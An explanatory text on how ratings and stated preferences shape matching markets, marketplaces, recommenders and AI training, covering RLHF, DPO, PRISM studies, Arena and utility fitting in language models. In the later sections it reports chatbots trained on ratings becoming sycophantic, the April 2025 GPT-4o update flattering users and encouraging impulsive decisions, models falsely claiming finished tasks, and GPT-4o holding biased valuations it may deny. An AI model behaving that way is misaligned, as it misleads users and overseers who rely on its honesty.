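Deferred acceptance, the matching procedure that Gale and Shapley published, avoids the problem for the side that applies. In the earlier example, Ann tries City Hospital, her first choice, loses the place to Bob and ends up at Lake Hospital. If she had ranked Lake first, she would have got the same post, and she would have missed the better one if City had preferred her to Bob. Trying City first doesn't hurt her chances at Lake, because Lake's acceptances are provisional. If Lake had already accepted someone it liked less, it would drop that person when Ann applied.

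If hospitals' first acceptances were final, Ann could lose both posts by applying to City first, so she might do better to rank Lake first. The rules therefore determine whether her list is good evidence of what she wants.

The hospitals don't have the same guarantee. Suppose Ann prefers City and Bob prefers Lake, while City prefers Bob and Lake prefers Ann. With honest lists, both doctors get their first choice. But if City claims that Ann is unacceptable, she applies to Lake, which drops Bob for her. Bob then applies to City, which gets the doctor it wanted by lying.

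Honesty can be the best strategy for the doctors because each doctor cares only about her own post. Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem does not rule this out, because it covers elections in which everyone shares one outcome and may rank the possible outcomes in any order. Honesty is guaranteed to be the best strategy only if doctors can list every hospital they would accept. If Ann could list only one hospital, she might sensibly leave out City.

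Recommenders, like matching, give each person a separate result, but they offer no such guarantee. Joan's ratings affect what the service shows other people and what it shows her next. On a marketplace, they can also affect the person she is rating.

### Why sellers' ratings rise

Employers on one large online labour market hire freelancers for work such as programming and data entry, then rate them from one to five stars. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) found that the average rating rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. The share of contracts with a perfect rating rose from 33% to 85%. Average ratings also rose on four other marketplaces, including one for renting homes.

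To check whether ratings had risen because freelancers improved, the researchers trained a program on early contracts to predict an employer's stars from the written comment, then applied it to later comments. By early 2016 the average rating was 4.86, but the program predicted only 4.25 from the comments. By this estimate, about two thirds of the rise was inflation, meaning higher ratings for the same satisfaction. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015. If employers' comments had also become more flattering, the true inflation would be larger.

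The platform also asked employers for private feedback, which it promised not to show to freelancers or other employers. Of those who said privately that they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28.4% gave four or more stars in public. Employers almost never gave good feedback in private and a low rating in public.

Filippas and colleagues explain this with a model in which work is either good or bad, and so are ratings. An employer who gets bad work gains a benefit b from saying so. But a bad rating lowers the freelancer's next wage by Δw, and a share cᵢ of that loss comes back to employer i, for example as guilt, complaints or lost cooperation. Employer i gives a false good rating if

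b ≤ cᵢΔw

The wage loss from a bad rating depends on how honestly other employers rate. Suppose half the freelancers do good work 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. Employers know this, see each freelancer's latest rating and pay what they expect the work to be worth. If everyone rates honestly, the wage is 0.68 after a good rating and 0.32 after a bad one, a loss of 0.36. If nobody ever gives a bad rating, a good rating carries no information and the wage is 0.50, so a single bad rating would lower it by 0.18. If b is 0.09 and the shares cᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the market settles where only 40% of employers who get bad work give a bad rating. As a result, 80% of ratings are good even though only half the work is.

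This explains why ratings end up too high, but it fits less well with the researchers' explanation of why ratings keep rising, which is that a bad rating hurts a freelancer more as bad ratings become rarer. In the model, the loss from a bad rating shrinks as more employers lie. The mismatch may arise because the model has only two ratings. On a five-star scale, four stars can come to mean what two stars used to mean, so a rating that was once harmless becomes damaging.

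In March 2015, after ten months of collecting private feedback, the platform began to publish each freelancer's average private score. It updated the average only after five new ratings, so freelancers usually couldn't tell which employer had given which score. Private scores immediately began to rise relative to what employers' comments predicted. The average increase was 0.13 points on a ten-point scale. This is small, but since freelancers could rarely trace a bad score, it suggests that employers were not just afraid of retaliation and may also have been reluctant to harm the freelancer. Filippas and colleagues also suggest that freelancers may have started asking for high private scores once those scores mattered.

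Rating inflation has proved difficult to fix. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) describes measures that marketplaces have tried, such as eBay's 2007 switch to anonymous ratings that only buyers give. It concludes that inflation largely remains, and that measures which work at first may have little long-term effect as people's rating habits change.

Inflated ratings can still be useful. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023) fitted a model to eBay data and found that, after 25 transactions, ratings would correctly identify a seller's type more than 95% of the time. A rare bad rating can be very informative when nearly all the others are good. Film ratings should be less inflated in this way, because viewers have little reason to worry about harming a film.

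### Raising an item in other people's feeds

Some people send false signals to help strangers. TikTok users, for instance, have organised campaigns to interact with books by marginalised authors because they believe the algorithm suppresses them. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2026), and 32 said they had interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds.

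They model when such a campaign works. The recommender works from a simplified version of the ratings table, which keeps strong patterns and drops those below a threshold. It recommends the item with the highest predicted rating for each person, and breaks ties by picking the more popular item. In the model, a majority of users like only popular items and a minority like only niche ones. All the majority's patterns are above the threshold, but even the minority's strongest pattern is below it. If everyone rates honestly, the majority get their favourites, and the minority get popular items that are worth nothing to them.

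Suppose 100 people rate a popular film 5 and a niche film 0, and four people do the reverse. The strength of each pattern, its singular value, is the square root of the sum of its squared ratings, which is 50 for the popular film and 10 for the niche one. If the recommender discards any pattern weaker than 20, it drops the second pattern and offers everyone the popular film.

Now 40 of the majority give the niche film a 4, although they have no interest in it. The strength of the second pattern rises to about 20.8, so the recommender keeps it. The four fans get the niche film, and everyone else still gets the popular one, since 5 is higher than 4. But if all 100 joined in, the campaign would fail. Liking the niche film would look almost the same as liking the popular one, the second pattern's strength would be only about 7.8, and the four fans would get the popular film again.

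Fedorova and colleagues prove that a campaign for a niche item succeeds under certain conditions on the number of participants and the rating they give. The item's fans must like nothing else, and the false rating must be lower than every majority user's rating of their own favourite. The item's fans are then better off, and nobody is worse off. The platform also benefits, whether it values accurate recommendations or total interaction. In the numerical example, the participants add 160 points of ratings.

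They also simulated a campaign using records from the book site Goodreads and a recommender based on a language model, which had to pick two of four books for each reader. The participants were 80% of the readers who liked the most popular books. Each added one of ten niche books to their shelf and interacted with earlier books by one, three or seven of the ten authors, depending on the version of the test. Before the campaign, the model recommended each niche book to between 7% and 58% of the test readers who had actually shelved it. Afterwards, it recommended each book to at least 90% of them in every version, with almost no loss of overall accuracy. However, each book had only 10 to 26 of these test readers, and few real campaigns could recruit 80% of mainstream users.

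The theory depends on the participants choosing an item that some people want. A recommender receives only the ratings, so it can't distinguish people helping a neglected author from people promoting a bad book.

### Skipping now to get better recommendations later

Joan can also send misleading signals for her own benefit. Suppose she wants calm music while she works, but she also loves a singer whose songs distract her. She listens for longer when those songs play, so a service that maximises listening time has a reason to keep playing them. To get calm music instead, she has to skip songs she would enjoy.

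Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates when this is worthwhile. As in the model of impulse and reflection, Joan decides reflectively whether to start listening, and impulse determines how long she continues. The service knows how each type of user tends to behave, but not whether Joan is the type who wants calm music or the type who wants the singer. It updates its estimate each time she accepts or refuses a recommendation. Users commit to a strategy first, and the service responds in whatever way maximises engagement.

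Let the singer be worth r(a) to Joan each time and calm music r(b), which is higher. She values each future recommendation at γ times the one before it, where γ is less than 1. If most users want the singer, the service starts with the singer. By always accepting, she gets r(a) every time, worth r(a)/(1 − γ) in total. If she refuses and the service then switches to calm music, she gets nothing now and r(b) every time afterwards, worth γr(b)/(1 − γ). Refusing is better if γ is greater than r(a)/r(b), or equivalently if

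1/(1 − γ) > r(b)/(r(b) − r(a))

Shirali calls the left side the user's effective horizon, which is roughly the number of recommendations she looks ahead. If calm music is worth 5 to her and the singer 4, her horizon must exceed 5. If the singer is worth 4.5, it must exceed 10, because she gives up more now to gain less later. A user with a shorter horizon keeps accepting the singer, and the service never learns that she preferred calm music. Getting calm music recommended is easier if enough other users also want it, since the service then favors the singer less strongly.

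A button for showing disinterest can help, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. Joan can accept the singer some of the time and press the button to show that she prefers calm music. If the singer holds her attention twice as long as calm music does and pressing the button lowers her payoff by 0.5, the horizon she needs drops from 5 to 3.5. The button helps less if the singer holds her attention for much longer, because she must refuse more often to make the singer unprofitable for the service.

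Shirali's results are theoretical, and they assume that Joan knows how much she values each kind of music and that the service accounts for her strategy. A service that treated her refusals as dislike of the singer might stop recommending songs she would love to hear on a Saturday night.

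## Ratings of AI responses as a training signal

A video service uses Joan's ratings to choose among films that already exist, whereas a chatbot's developer can use her ratings of the chatbot's answers to change what it writes. If raters tend to prefer a certain kind of answer, training makes the model write more of that kind, whether or not the preference was sensible.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a video game and trained a program on their choices, so nobody had to write a formula for good performance. OpenAI applied the method to summaries in 2020 and to models that follow instructions in 2022, the year it released ChatGPT.

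### From comparisons to a trained model

Suppose Joan asks a chatbot how to prepare for her job interview. The developer starts with a language model that can already write a reasonable answer, has it write two, and asks an annotator which is better. From many such comparisons, the developer fits the reward model, a neural network that gives an answer y to a question x the score r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry formula links the scores to the choices:

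P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). A reward model calculates its scores from the text, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score well. Training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where π(y | x) is the chance that the model in training gives answer y to question x, and π₀(y | x) is the same chance for the starting model. The second term penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. This matters because the reward model is least reliable for answers unlike any that the annotators saw. The best solution is

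π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

β determines how often the trained model gives the answer a minority prefers. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either of two answers, and 80% of annotators prefer the first, so the reward model scores it higher by ln 4. If β is 1, the trained model writes the first answer 80% of the time. If β is 0.5, the odds rise from 4:1 to 16:1, and it writes the first answer 94% of the time. If β is 0.1, the odds are about a million to one, so the 20% who prefer the second answer practically never get it.

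Each step relies on an assumption about the raters.

| Step | Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting comparisons | Raters can tell which answer is better | An annotator can't check a claim about employment law and picks the more confident answer |
| Fitting the reward model | Raters share one scale, and their disagreements are random errors | Some want a short answer and others a detailed one |
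| Training the language model | Raters would also prefer the new answers that score highest | Lists helped in the answers they compared, so the model now puts everything in lists |
| Releasing the chatbot | Users want what the raters wanted | Joan needs criticism of her interview answers, but the raters liked praise |

### Direct preference optimisation

In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues showed that a developer can train the language model on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation, rearranges the formula for the best solution to give the reward:

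r(x, y) = β ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β ln Z(x)

The last term depends only on the question, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from another's. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a quantity to minimise for each comparison in which y₁ beat y₂:

−ln σ(β ln[π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)] − β ln[π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)])

Training therefore increases the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's from its starting value. Suppose the winner's probability goes from 2% to 4% and the loser's from 2% to 1%. Dividing each new probability by the old one gives 2 for the winner and 0.5 for the loser, and 2 divided by 0.5 is 4. With β at 1, the predicted odds that raters prefer the winner are therefore 4 to 1, or an 80% chance.

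The shortcut still assumes that all raters share one scale, and it gives each judgement a lot of weight. If only one annotator compared two answers, the quantity that training minimizes keeps falling as the loser's probability approaches zero. Only other comparisons or stopping training early prevent the model from treating that one vote as certain.

### Human ratings in 2026

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) still describes learning from preferences as the dominant way to align AI systems with what people want. But human preference may be only one of several rewards. OpenAI scores ChatGPT's answers during training for correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's written rules and whether users like them, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The weight given to each score affects how the model behaves.

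Laboratories also buy a lot of human judgement. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), Handshake's annualised revenue from AI training rose from $550 million in January 2026 to nearly $1 billion in April, and a competitor, Mercor, passed $1 billion. These figures don't separate ratings from other kinds of training data.

Some developers replace some human ratings with ratings from other AI models. Broukhim and colleagues found that AI ratings can at least show where human ratings are most needed. When an AI model scored two answers far apart, a single human rater agreed with the full human panel about which was better 76% to 78% of the time. When the AI scores were close, they agreed only 49% to 52% of the time.

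### What people reward in an answer

PRISM, a public data set collected in late 2023, records both what people say they want from a chatbot and how they rate its answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, an October 2026 working paper by Chen, Zheng and Zhu, analysed 29,347 of these answers, rated by 1,396 people. Participants first used sliders to report how important various qualities were to them, such as being factual, safe or creative. They then held about six conversations each. In each conversation, up to four of 21 language models answered the same opening question, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100.

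The researchers compared answers to the same question, so differences between people or topics couldn't explain the results. They also adjusted for the model that wrote each answer and the answer's position on the screen. The table shows how ratings changed when a feature rose by one standard deviation.

| Feature of the answer | Did the survey ask about it? | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.56 |
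| Similarity to the question | Yes, as helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.93 |
| Freedom from defects such as repetition | Yes, as coherence | +1.58 |
| Cautions and caveats | Yes, as safety | +0.05 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | No | −2.14 |

The survey never mentioned the strongest influence on this list. These are associations, and longer answers may score higher because they contain more information. The effect was smaller, at 1.84 points, in later turns, where people rated two answers from the same model.

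People called safety important but gave AI responses no extra points for cautions. Chen and colleagues show that whether people seem to know what they want depends on how a study measures safety and the other qualities. They used three measures for each quality and tested whether people who considered it more important also rewarded it more.

There was no match when a simple count from the text was used. For factuality, this was the number of numerals and capitalised words per 100 words. Someone can care a lot about facts without wanting more of these. The count was also almost unrelated to how factual participants thought an answer was, and the answer's length was a better guide.

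The second measure combined twelve features of the text, weighted by how well each predicted people's impressions of the quality. By this measure, people who prioritised a quality one standard deviation more gave it 0.33 more rating points. The figure rose to 0.85 with the third measure, which was other participants' average opinion of the model that wrote the answer. So people who prioritised factual answers did favour models that others found factual.

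That result could have arisen because some models are better at everything, and opinions of a model's different qualities were very closely correlated. But when the researchers paired each priority with opinions about a different quality, the match disappeared. A smaller match remained after they adjusted for each model's overall quality. The averages may do better partly because they are less noisy than the other two measures, so the study doesn't prove that people think in terms of general impressions. It does show that using only text counts would have underestimated how well people know their own priorities.

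The researchers learned more about length from specific requests than from the sliders. People who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight in their other conversations, including later ones. The program that searched the comments missed most such requests, especially indirect ones, so these results apply to people who asked plainly.

### How little personal information helped

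Participants differed consistently in how much they rewarded length. On a standardised scale, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights are normally distributed, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers, other things being equal.

Six conversations were too few to identify a person's weights. When Chen and colleagues estimated the weights separately from two halves of each person's conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only about 0.02 across all the features. They also tried to predict which of two answers a person would rate higher in a conversation withheld from the program. A model that treated everyone alike was right 65.8% of the time. Adding the most helpful kinds of personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model that still treated everyone alike raised it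 by 1.11. Adding demographic information made the predictions worse.

All of these ratings are of models from 2023. PRISM also instructed the models to keep answers under 50 words, and the median answer in the analysis was 57 words long. Extra words may add more to an answer that short than to one that already fills a page, so the 5.56 points may not apply to current chatbots.

### Training on the same people's ratings

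*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a model learns from these ratings. In September 2025, the researchers invited 530 of the original participants back to talk to four versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which. The first was a standard Llama model from Meta. The second had learned from everyone's PRISM ratings through direct preference optimisation. The third used the same ratings but also learned a short code for each person. The fourth had no extra training but received a written description of the person.

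| Version | Chosen as best first answer | Rating after the conversation, compared with the standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ratings, with a personal code | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Standard model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Written description of the person | 17.7% | −3.61 |

Training on ratings clearly helped, but the personal code added only about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Chen and colleagues also found that personal information contributes little, though both studies rely on the same short histories.

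Part of the improvement came from longer answers. First answers from the two trained versions averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the standard model and 262 for the version with a written description. The trained versions had learned to write longer answers even though the answers rated for their training were deliberately short. Every 100 extra characters multiplied an answer's odds of being the favourite by 1.57. After the researchers adjusted for length, the version trained on everyone's ratings lost much of its advantage, but the version with personal codes kept a significant lead over the standard model.

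The trained versions also became more sycophantic, meaning that they agreed with and flattered users too readily. A language model that graded the conversations on a ten-point scale found increases of 0.50 points in sycophancy, 0.63 in attempts to act like a friend and 0.46 in specific, tailored content. Participants gave higher ratings for all three. At a given length, one more point of specificity was associated with 4.9 more rating points, and one more point of sycophancy with 2.3. The ratings therefore reflected a liking for flattery as well as a real improvement in the responses.

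Kirk and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4o play each participant. When it held its own conversations, it reproduced the overall order of the four versions almost exactly. But when it read a participant's actual conversations, it picked that person's favourite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings of the same conversations agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. AI raters may be adequate for ranking chatbots on average, but they are a poor substitute for asking a particular person.

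### Reading an answer and hearing it

Developers of voice assistants often convert written answers to speech and assume that people will prefer the same answers in both forms. Broukhim and colleagues tested this with 100 questions from the PRISM dataset, each with two answers. About half of their 94 participants read the answers, and the rest heard a synthetic voice speak the same words. Roughly nine people rated each answer in each form.

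One person's rating turned out to be a weak guide to what others would say. The researchers measured reliability, which is roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from the answers and not from the raters or chance. For a single rater it was 0.24 in text and 0.31 in audio. Averaging k raters raises a single rater's reliability ρ to

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With nine raters, the reliability of the average rating is 9 × 0.24 / (1 + 8 × 0.24), or about 0.74, for text and about 0.81 for audio. Reliability of 0.75 or higher is commonly considered "good", so nine raters were enough for audio and almost enough for text. Three or four raters gave moderate reliability. Noisier labels than these can still be used to train a reward model, because it learns from many similar comparisons, but they aren't suitable for an evaluation that depends on individual answers.

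The two groups preferred the same answer for only 53 of the 100 questions, about what chance would produce. Some of the disagreement must be noise, since any two groups of nine readers would sometimes disagree, and the groups agreed more often when preferences were strong. But the form mattered more for the 40 questions that made sense only with the earlier conversation, where the preferred answer changed 68% of the time, compared with 35% for the rest.

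Listeners rewarded length less than readers did, perhaps because they couldn't skim. In both groups, the second answer scored about 2.6 points higher just because it came second. A developer can balance this by varying the order, but if each pair has only one rater, the individual labels will still be biased.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

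In its second, longer account, OpenAI traces the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and newer data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

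For example, suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The candid answer wins on the main signal alone. If the developer adds the thumbs score with a weight of 0.5, the answers tie at 1.05, and with any greater weight the flattering answer wins, even though it still scores lower on the main signal.

OpenAI relied partly on the same kind of evidence when it checked the update before release. It gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used the model. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response, a decision it later called wrong.

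OpenAI did not say in either of its accounts how much of the change came from thumbs, and it called its explanation an early assessment. Kirk and colleagues' experiment makes the explanation more plausible, because their models became more sycophantic after training on deliberate ratings from paid participants, without any thumbs data. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the second, it said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its pre-release checks, and that concerns about a model's behaviour could now block a release even when user tests looked good.

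### Ranking models by public vote

Ratings also help people choose between models. The best-known public ranking began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one or declares a tie. Hiding the names prevents brand loyalty from affecting the vote. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and reports scores on a scale like the one used for chess ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

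In April 2025 Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place, which puzzled people who had tried it. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that Meta may have entered a version "optimized for conversationality" rather than the one available to users.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, published a broader criticism based on two million votes and 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the site. They made four main complaints:

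- Some companies could test many private versions and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4.
- Google's and OpenAI's models each received about a fifth of all the votes and questions, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared about 30%.
- Companies could train on those questions. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in training from none to 70% increased a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%.
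- The site had stopped showing 205 models to voters, although it listed only 47 as retired. A model that no longer meets new opponents can keep an outdated score.

Publishing only the best result inflates the published score because every score contains some error. Singh and colleagues entered two copies of one model, which scored 1069 and 1054. The operators replied that these scores were within the margin of error, which was ±27 for the first. That is a fair answer to the charge that the scores were inconsistent, but errors of that size also mean that a developer could gain by publishing only its best score. If ±27 is a 95% margin, the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 28 points too high on average.

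The bias shrinks as new votes come in after release. Arena, as the site now calls itself, estimated it at 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said it then falls towards zero. The operators also argued that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that they had published their policy in March 2024. They said they showed the best models more often to give visitors better answers. They pointed out that the related test in the training experiment used an AI judge instead of human votes. They promised to mark retired models and, if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, to label a score provisional until it had 2,000 new votes.

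These changes would reduce the statistical error but not remove the incentive to submit many versions and hide the weak ones. The programmer Simon Willison complained that the site had ignored this point in its first replies.

Even an unbiased count records only what voters like. Surge AI examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, arguing that voters reward confident, well-formatted answers over correct ones. Surge sells human ratings and competes with Arena for customers, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But its argument is consistent with the PRISM findings on length and lists, and visitors who ask a question because they don't know the answer will have trouble noticing an error.

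The criticism didn't hurt Arena's business. The company has collected more than 10 million votes and sells detailed analyses of them to AI companies, including some that it ranks. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October 2026, up from $1.7 billion in January.

Arena has also begun to measure more than preference, including factual accuracy and performance on longer tasks. According to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, a new ranking measures whether models take actions that users didn't request, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. Users might well vote for a model that falsely claims to have finished a task if they believe it.

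## What it means for an algorithm to want something

People say that a feed wants them to keep scrolling, or that a chatbot wants to please them. They could mean any of three things:

- Designers gave the system an objective, such as a score to maximise.
- The system behaves as if it were maximising something, whatever its designers intended.
- The system has preferences of its own.

Each claim needs different evidence.

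### Ranking weights as an assigned objective

On 13 August 2026, according to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, X added the weights behind its feed to its public code. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that a model makes about sixty predictions for each post, such as the chance that this viewer will like it or reply to it and how many seconds she will look at it. Like LinkedIn's system, the feed ranks posts by a weighted sum of these predictions. With just three of the terms, the score is

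0.5 × P(like) + 5 × P(reply) + 0.004 × expected seconds of viewing

Suppose Joan might see two posts, a photograph of a glacier and an argument about the ending of *Titanic*. According to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, X's 2023 code gave replies a weight of 13.5 instead of 5. The last column uses that older weight and leaves the other two unchanged.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Viewing time | Score, replies at 5 | Score, replies at 13.5 |
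|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glacier | 20% | 1% | 10 seconds | 0.19 | 0.275 |
| Argument | 4% | 2% | 15 seconds | 0.18 | 0.35 |

The glacier post ranks first with today's weight, and the argument post ranks first with the older one. They tie when the weight is 6. Other rules can also change the order. X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts Joan doesn't follow by 0.75, so the glacier post would drop to about 0.14 if she didn't follow its author. If Joan and the author of the argument post follow each other, the weight on replies to an original post rises to 20, and the argument post scores 0.48.

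The predictions about Joan are the same throughout, so the reversals reflect X's preferences, not hers. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan notes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that platforms often adjust such weights, and Twitter updated its published file soon after releasing it in 2023. Joan can influence the predictions by marking posts as "not interested", but X decides how much that counts. Stanford HAI's *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees with You* describes research that found a mismatch between the content of X's feed and users' stated values.

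The weights also compensate for how rare an action is, so they don't show exactly what X values. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, reports that sharing a post by copying its link has a weight of 20, forty times that of a like. When people concluded that one report, at −234, must cancel 468 likes, X added a note explaining that the weights multiply probabilities, not counts, and that a report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like. If Joan has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.012.

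X's feed therefore has an objective in the same sense that a spreadsheet sorted by price does. If an engineer changes a weight in the configuration file, the program sorts by the new total. The formula gives the program no preference between the old weights and the new ones.

### Why a thermostat passes

A system's choices from a finite set of options fit a utility function if they are complete and transitive, whatever its designers intended. A thermostat set to 20 degrees meets these conditions. It turns the heater on below 20 degrees and off above, so we can describe it as maximising −|T − 20|, where T is the room temperature. But with only two actions, it could hardly fail to meet the conditions, because a cycle needs at least three options.

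Stricter versions of the test would exclude a thermostat. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's version requires a ranking of gambles, and a thermostat can't choose between a guaranteed 19 degrees and an even chance of 18 or 20. It also won't close a window if the heater breaks, as a person who wanted a warm room might.

Philosophers disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent or only behaves like one. Daniel Dennett proposed treating the question as a choice about how to explain its behaviour. An observer who takes the "intentional stance" explains a system's behaviour in terms of beliefs and goals, and can do so without claiming to have found either inside it. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) states a version of this idea mathematically.

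One approach describes a system by its policy, which gives the probability of each action after any history of inputs and actions. An observer then imagines an environment that responds to the actions and sometimes produces a success, which the system may not be able to detect. If no other policy has a higher chance of at least one success in that environment, the observer may treat the system as believing it is in that environment and aiming for that success. The imagined environment doesn't have to resemble the real one.

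Every system passes this test. If the imagined success is equally likely whatever the system does, any policy is optimal, including doing nothing.

A stricter test requires the system's policy to be the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues prove that the systems that pass are exactly the deterministic ones, which always do the same thing after the same history. A policy that chooses at random is a mixture of deterministic policies. If the mixture is optimal, those policies are optimal too, so it is not the only optimal one. Conversely, for any deterministic system, the observer can imagine an environment in which a single departure from its actual behaviour makes success impossible. On this reading, the thermostat believes that it can never succeed if it once fails to switch on below 20 degrees.

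The stricter test clearly doesn't measure wanting, because a thermostat passes it and a language model that picks its words partly at random fails. Limits on memory also complicate the result, because a driver who can't remember which junction he has reached may do best by choosing at random.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that many goals fit the same behaviour if the observer can also vary the assumptions about the person's errors. McGregor and colleagues assume that the system makes no errors and vary its assumed beliefs instead, and again many goals fit. They acknowledge that their framework doesn't determine which attribution is the most natural or useful. Saying that a system's goal is to do exactly what it does is useless for prediction, because the observer has to know the behaviour already. A goal is a better explanation if it is simpler than the behaviour and predicts choices the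 observer hasn't yet seen.

### Fitting utilities to language models

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues applied a test of this kind to 23 language models. They used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Each question asked which of two outcomes the model would prefer and allowed only the answers A and B. The researchers repeated the questions, swapped the order of the outcomes and combined the answers for each pair into a probability that the model would prefer one outcome to the other.

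They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which each outcome has its own average value and variance. The fitted model uses 1,000 numbers to describe all 124,750 pairs of the 500 outcomes. To ask fewer questions, the program concentrated on pairs whose scores were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons.

The larger models gave more decisive answers, and the fitted values predicted their answers more accurately. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of all sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the quarter expected from random answers. In larger models, the value of a gamble was also closer to the probability-weighted average value of its prizes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theory requires.

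Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. For the largest models, the answer was the option with the highest fitted value more than 60% of the time. In another test, a simple program estimated these fitted values from the network's internal activity, more accurately for larger models. This suggests that the values correspond to something the network computes and are not only a summary of its answers.

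Some of the fitted values were disturbing. Those for GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny any such preference if asked directly. The researchers calculated this ratio by fitting a curve of the form a ln N + b to the values of saving N lives in each country. Because the curve is logarithmic, modest differences in value become large ratios of lives. If a is 1 for both countries, a difference of 2.3 in b gives a ratio of ten to one.

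It is less clear whether these preferences are the models' own. The models' values became more alike as the models grew, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. A model that had only learned which preferences people usually express would also give coherent answers. People pick up preferences from those around them too, so learning preferences from data doesn't rule out their being the model's own. But the models' preferences are easy to replace. The researchers trained a small Llama model on the answers of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

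### Order, wording and patterned inconsistency

Combining both orders of a question can hide unstable answers. A model that always answers A will choose each outcome half the time, which will look like indifference in the fitted preferences.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between a sooner and a later option, over ten time horizons, and kept the results for each order of the options separate. At horizons of one to five years, several model families changed their answers more than half the time when the options swapped places. Describing the situation differently changed some models' share of long-term choices by more than 20 percentage points but barely affected others.

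*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that errors of this kind aren't random. If they were, they would be compatible with one underlying ranking. The paper uses strong stochastic transitivity, a stricter condition than the weak version economists test in people. If a model chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time.

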